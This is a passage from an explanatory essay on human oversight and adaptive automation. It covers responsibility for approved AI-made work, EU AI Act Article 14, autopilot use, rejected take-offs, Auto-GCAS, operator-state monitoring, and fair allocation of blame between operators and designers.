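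Dissanayake and colleagues argue that giving a user final approval does not make her meaningfully responsible if she does not understand what she is approving. They did not measure how responsible participants felt. One participant said she would have checked more if the tasks had mattered, so the experiment may underestimate how careful people are at work, though even someone who feels entirely responsible can run the wrong test.

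### Does AI-made work feel like one's own?

Research on writing with AI offers better evidence about people's feelings. It examines psychological ownership, the sense that something is "mine" regardless of who legally owns it. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) links this sense to pride, attachment and responsibility, and warns that writing tools may weaken these feelings while saving people effort.

People generally feel more ownership when they contribute more, and clicking "approve" is a very small contribution. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer instructions. The paper also describes an earlier study in which people felt more ownership of a text when they worked suggestions into it by hand than when software inserted them. Similarly, in the flight simulator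 experiment, people felt less agency when they only pressed the button.

Feeling that a text is yours can also differ from being named as its author. When an AI assistant wrote a whole postcard, people did not feel that the message was theirs, but they did not credit the AI as its author either. Someone could therefore sign a report and accept responsibility for it without feeling that it is hers. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites research in which people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, while personalising the text was not enough.

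These findings support the link between control and a feeling close to responsibility, but the studies did not test whether people who felt more ownership found more mistakes. Ownership could make people better or worse at finding them. A person who has written long instructions knows what she wanted and may notice more easily when she doesn't get it. But people also tend to value things more when they helped to design them, and may be reluctant to look for faults. An experiment could test this by asking some people to write long instructions and others short ones, planting the same errors in the results, and counting how many each group finds.

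### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who can get a loan. Article 14 says that companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
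- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because Cymek and Manzey's second inspectors checked less only when they could see a reliable colleague's ratings.

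These duties do not apply yet because amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so the experiments above are evidence about the kind of oversight the Act relies on, but not about the systems it regulates.

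Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these safeguards. The students Skitka tested and the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had received similar warnings and still missed many faults. Article 14 requires companies to make awareness possible, and a warning in a manual might satisfy a lenient regulator without changing what anyone does.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Putting a human in charge may then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable without making it safer, and the human may take the blame for its failures, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence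 that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many of the failures come from badly designed tasks. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) argues that supervisors need relevant information at the right time more than they need to see everything an agent does. It proposes showing developers how an agent's changes affect a program's structure when they evaluate those changes. The high rejection rate for plans gives this reply some support, as does the better performance of people who judged only 18 plainly worded requests.

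Anthropic makes a related argument in its study of agent autonomy. It opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It puts more weight on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The company would benefit from lighter rules, but its own imperfect test of permission prompts supports its point about approvals. Article 14 doesn't require approval of every action either.

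New designs for oversight need testing, even when they sound like improvements. In Yan's experiment, letting people write their own permission rules made protection worse, though they felt no less in control. Companies could test their overseers by planting faults and counting how many they catch, as airports do with fake weapons in X-ray images. That would meet part of Green's demand for evidence and give a regulator much more information than a record of who clicked "approve".

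## When should the machine, not the operator, decide who is in control?

The case for letting the machine decide is strongest in an emergency that leaves no time for a person to choose. In simulated take-offs with a possible engine failure, some people who kept full authority ran off the end of the runway, but nobody did when the computer could take over. The case is much weaker when the decision depends on a guess about whether the operator is tired or overloaded. Operators can also agree in advance to what the machine may do, so they keep some of the choice without having to make it in a crisis.

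### Why a useful aid goes unused

An operator who controls her automation has to spend time switching it on, and the help may not be worth that time. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, studied this problem with a simulated scout helicopter. Five people each flew the scout alone in search of cargo and enemy craft, while also commanding four other helicopters by typing instructions that took 5 to 15 seconds each. An autopilot could fly the scout while they typed, at up to 75 percent of the top manual speed.

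The experimenters expected people to switch on the autopilot before typing and switch it off afterwards, but nobody did. Two people used it almost all the time, and one hardly ever used it. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times.

Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, which was often as long as the typing itself. A rough calculation with these figures shows why people might not bother. Suppose the scout stops whenever nobody is flying it, including while the pilot programs the autopilot. Programming takes E seconds and typing takes D seconds. With the autopilot, the scout covers as much ground during the typing as it would in 0.75 × D seconds of fast manual flying. Without it, the pilot can spend the E seconds flying by hand. The autopilot is therefore worth engaging only if:

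0.75 × D > E

| Programming | Typing | Manual flying the autopilot replaces | Worth engaging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 11.25 seconds | Yes |
| 7.5 seconds | 10 seconds | 7.5 seconds | No difference |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.75 seconds | No |

On the same assumptions, leaving the autopilot on throughout would cover more ground than flying by hand if typing took up more than a quarter of the session. So the people who nearly always used the autopilot and the person who hardly ever did may both have had good reasons.

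Kirlik's own, more complete model is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of repeated choices in a situation that changes partly by chance. Its four states are defined by whether the scout is under manual or automatic control and whether the pilot has something to type. Each state earns points at a certain rate, and the model is used to find the switching rule that earns the most in the long run. That rule depends on how long the aid takes to engage and disengage, how well it performs compared with the person, how often other tasks arise, how long they last and the penalty for delaying them. Kirlik (1993) concluded that many participants may have been right not to use the autopilot as its designers intended.

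The scout coasted safely to a halt when nobody was flying it, so ignoring it for a few seconds did little harm. An aid would be more useful in an aircraft that could hit something. Designers can also make the aid more useful by making it quicker to engage.

Operators may still fail to use an aid that is worth the effort. *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (Inagaki, 2003) cites William Rouse's argument that people who most need help have the least attention to spare for arranging it. It also describes research by Harris and colleagues, in which tired people were less likely to switch automation on even when they were supposed to. In another of their experiments, letting the computer switch it on seemed more beneficial when workload could rise suddenly. But Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed one of their tasks better when they decided for themselves.

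### Workload, competence and unpredictability

In their 2007 paper on delegation, Miller and Parasuraman described a trade-off between workload, unpredictability and competence, which is how well the person and machine together handle the situations they meet. In the convoy mission, the team is more competent if each vehicle can search in several ways, but either the operator or the software has to choose between them. If the operator chooses, she has more work, as the students with the space bar found. If the software chooses, she has less work but cannot be as sure what the vehicles will do. Giving each vehicle only one way to search avoids both problems but makes the team less competent.

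A better design can ease this trade-off. For example, an operator who can call a whole play by name can start a complicated plan with little effort, but she still has to decide when to call it.

Inagaki explains how a machine that decides who is in control can surprise its operator. Its rules may distinguish between two conditions that look almost the same to her. If she thinks one applies and the machine detects the other, it will do something she did not expect. To avoid this, she may have to keep checking the machine's mode, which takes some of the attention the automation was supposed to save.

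Switching control too often can also make people perform worse. In an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Very short cycles disrupted people's performance. A system that switches control at every small rise or fall in workload could have the same effect.

### An engine failure on the runway

Inagaki's main argument for giving a machine authority concerns a rejected take-off. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches a decision speed called V1, the pilot should stop. At or above V1, she should take off and then make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. She may have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to brake.

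Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, models this decision. The alert may be false, and the pilot may judge it correctly, misjudge it or hesitate. If she hesitates, she can adopt a trustful policy and assume the engine has failed, or a distrustful one and assume it is working. The model includes three kinds of loss: taking off when she should have stopped, stopping unnecessarily, and running off the runway because she tried to stop too late. Inagaki then compares the expected loss (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) under each policy with the expected loss if an automated system decides.

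| When the alert comes | Who can still begin to stop by V1? | Whose decision has the lowest expected loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot or computer | The pilot's |
| Closer to V1 | The computer, or a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Only the computer | Depends on the situation |
| Too close to V1 for anyone to react | Neither | The computer's |

An example with invented numbers shows how the answer can reverse. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are false, and each unnecessary stop counts as a loss of 1. Early in the take-off, a computer that obeys every alert loses 20. A pilot who recognises half of the false alerts loses 10. If she also ignores one real alert, at a loss of 5, she loses 15 in total, still less than the computer.

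If all 100 alerts come too late for anyone to stop safely, continuing is right every time, whether or not the engine has failed, so a computer that always continues makes no mistakes. If the pilot tries to stop in only five cases, and each overrun counts as a loss of 100, she loses 500. Her ability to recognise false alerts no longer helps, because she should continue either way.

Inagaki also considered whether a better display could let the pilot keep her authority. The display would show "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", which means something different before and after V1. In the model, this removes the computer's advantage in the last phase. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested the idea in a flight simulator in 1999. The messages helped people decide correctly, but some still overran the runway when they had full authority. None did when the computer could take over to continue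 the take-off.

The simulator result matters because a mathematical proof depends on its assumptions about how bad each outcome would be and how pilots make mistakes. The result also suggests that feeling responsible would help little here, because a pilot is already paying attention during take-off and caring more about the outcome will not give her more time.

This case is narrow because the computer briefly takes over one decision, and the right answer depends mostly on a speed it can measure. Inagaki does not recommend full automation, since his model favours the pilot when she has time to judge the alert. He also warns that a computer with authority can fail, so operators may have to monitor it as well as do their own work.

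### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force already gives a machine this kind of authority in its automatic ground collision avoidance system, which *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes. When the computer predicts that a fighter will hit the ground, it warns the pilot to pull up. If she responds strongly enough, it does nothing more. If she does not respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

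The Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving about a dozen pilots. In 2016, for example, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of its dive without requiring his consent, which he could not have given.

The concern with Auto-GCAS is that pilots will leave more of their safety to the system. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots, who generally trusted the system but remained sceptical to a healthy degree. The researchers also found that a display cue showing the system was about to act could change how pilots flew. A pilot might, for instance, use the cue to judge how low she can fly, which would be dangerous if the system were off or had the wrong terrain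 data.

A driving experiment by Inagaki shows that people can quickly come to depend on a warning. Twenty students used cruise control that could brake gently but not hard. In the first three trials, they had to judge for themselves when to take over. In the next seven, an alert told them each time the car ahead braked too hard for the system. In the eleventh trial, the alert failed, and the students responded significantly later than before.

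This result counts more against systems that only warn than against those that also act, since the students would have been safer if the car had braked for them. Judging the fighter system requires comparing the crashes it prevents with any caused by pilots relying on it. Saving a dozen pilots is a strong reason to keep the system, but it doesn't show that pilots are as careful as before.

### Asking first, or agreeing in advance

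A machine can also propose a change in who is in control and leave the decision to the operator. Inagaki compares several ways of doing this in a car with automatic steering, when the driver has not touched the wheel for a while and the computer determines that she should steer.

| What the computer tells the driver | What happens if she does not answer |
|---|---|
| "You seem to be bored." | The car keeps steering |
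| "Shall I let you drive yourself?" | The car keeps steering |
| "I will hand over control to you in a few seconds." | She has to steer, ready or not |
| "I have just handed over control to you." | She already has to steer |
| Nothing | She may think the car is still steering |

The system's default matters most when the driver is asleep and cannot answer. If the car turned off its automatic steering unless she objected within a few seconds, it would hand control to someone who cannot drive. Requiring her consent is safer because the steering stays on until she answers. In the fighter, a veto is safer, because the plane could hit the ground while the system waited for the pilot's consent. Designers should therefore choose whichever option is safest if nobody answers, even if that means using consent for one change and a veto for another.

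Computer simulations by Inagaki and Furukawa support automatic braking when the car ahead brakes hard. A system that only told the driver to brake led to significantly more accidents than one that braked if the driver did not respond or one that braked while warning the driver. Inagaki and colleagues had proposed the last design, in which the machine acts while telling the person what it is doing, to reduce surprises in emergencies. The simulations depend on assumptions about how drivers' attention fades, so they are weaker evidence than tests with real drivers.

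The best arrangement also depends on what designers want to achieve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear power plant. The procedure was quickest when operators had a short time to veto each automatic action. Their mental workload was lowest when the machine acted without waiting and informed them afterwards.

Setting rules in advance means that no one has to decide during an emergency who is in control. The Aegis naval combat system, for example, has one mode in which a person must press the fire button and another in which the system defends the ship automatically, because there may be no time for anyone to act. Inagaki argues that a machine may take a life-saving action without a direct order if the operator has approved such actions beforehand.

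Inagaki's example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had extended the speed brakes, panels that slow an aircraft and help it descend. When the ground warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied full thrust, but nobody retracted the brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Pilots would almost never want full thrust and speed brakes together, so a rule to retract the brakes automatically at full thrust would have been easy to agree to. Inagaki believes it could have prevented the crash.

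Most rules are harder to write. In Yan's experiment, people who set permission rules for an AI assistant blocked fewer harmful actions than people who were asked to approve each action. Rules made in advance are probably most useful when the emergency is easy to define and the right response is nearly always the same. They also give the operator time to learn what the machine will do, which makes it more predictable without adding work during the emergency.

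### When the machine monitors the operator

Some adaptive systems respond to the operator's condition rather than to an event such as an engine failure. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review of research for the US Army, describes systems that use heart activity, brain activity, eye movements or the phase of flight to determine when a pilot needs more help and when she has too little to do.

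Sensors can detect a change in a person, but the cause is often unclear. A driver who has stopped steering may be bored, relying too much on the car, or falling asleep.

Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, develops this objection. He cites a 2026 review by Rivas-Vidal and colleagues, which found that workload, fatigue and stress have overlapping physical signs. Rindfuss and colleagues (2025) modelled changes in trust from physiological signals and behaviour, but their approach had limits when applied to new people. Adding sensors may not solve the problem, because one head movement or a general rise in effort can affect several measurements at once and make them seem to confirm each other.

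Even a correct reading of the operator's state would not show that the machine should intervene. Vogl separates three claims that each need their own evidence: that the operator is in a certain state, that something will go wrong if nothing changes, and that a particular intervention would help. For example, a pilot may be working very hard and still flying well, and taking a task away could interrupt her or leave her unsure who is doing what.

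In Vogl's hypothetical example, a pilot is flying an approach by hand in a simulator. Her body shows signs of effort, but she is on course and answers the radio promptly, so the system does nothing. Later her gaze narrows, her replies slow down and she starts to drift. The system still cannot determine whether she is tired or overloaded, but it predicts that she will drift too far within the next 30 seconds. It leaves the controls alone and postpones an unimportant reminder, so a wrong prediction would only make the reminder late.

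This is a sensible way to limit the harm from a mistaken reading, but Vogl presents no data showing that it works. He says researchers should test it against simpler systems and reject the extra complexity if it does not improve decisions or results. They could, for example, compare it with the brain-wave system that Bailey and colleagues tested, which made no forecasts.

Monitoring also has a drawback that performance scores don't measure. Inagaki notes that some operators will not want to be monitored by sensors all the time. If employers can use the recordings to discipline people, operators may try to look alert or avoid wearing the sensors.

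### Who can fairly be held responsible?

A person can be responsible for an outcome while somebody or something else has the authority to decide how the work is done. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) calls this a double bind, a term taken from David Woods.

Fairness requires responsibility and authority to match as closely as possible. An operator should be held responsible for a decision only if she had the power, information and time to make it differently. The table applies this principle to each arrangement.

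| Arrangement | What the operator can fairly answer for | What designers and employers should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses the level during work | Her choice, if she had time to make it | Workloads that leave her no time to choose |
| The machine proposes and she confirms | Approving something she could have checked | Unclear proposals, and what happens if she cannot reply |
| The machine acts unless she objects | Ignoring an action she had time to judge | Warnings she could miss or had too little time to answer |
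| She sets the rules in advance | Rules she understood and was free to change | Situations the rules could not reasonably cover |
| The machine decides alone | Her own actions before and after it takes over | The machine's decision and its timing |

During a take-off, responsibility might change within seconds. If the computer overrides the pilot for two seconds to continue the take-off, the designers should accept responsibility for that decision and the pilot should not, though she still has to fly the aircraft safely afterwards. Investigators would need a record of who had control at each moment. This division of responsibility departs from Billings's principle that the pilot must be in command because she bears ultimate responsibility for the flight.

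Keeping the final say can also put an operator in an unfair position. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after their collision-avoidance systems advised one crew to descend and the other to climb, but both descended. The crew advised to climb had the authority to do otherwise, and an air traffic controller had told them to descend. Pilots are supposed to respond to these systems within five seconds, so blaming the crew alone would ignore how little time they had to resolve two conflicting instructions.

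An employer that monitors its operators can be expected to know when they are struggling. If sensors show that an operator has been struggling for an hour and nobody relieves her, her employer shares the blame for what she misses. She also cannot fairly be blamed for failing to act on a message that the system hid or delayed to reduce her workload.

An operator's advance approval of the rules matters only if the operator could have refused. A pilot who has to sign them as a condition of employment is mostly accepting the employer's decision. Pilots accept some responsibility for how the rules work when they help to write them, practise with them and can change them.
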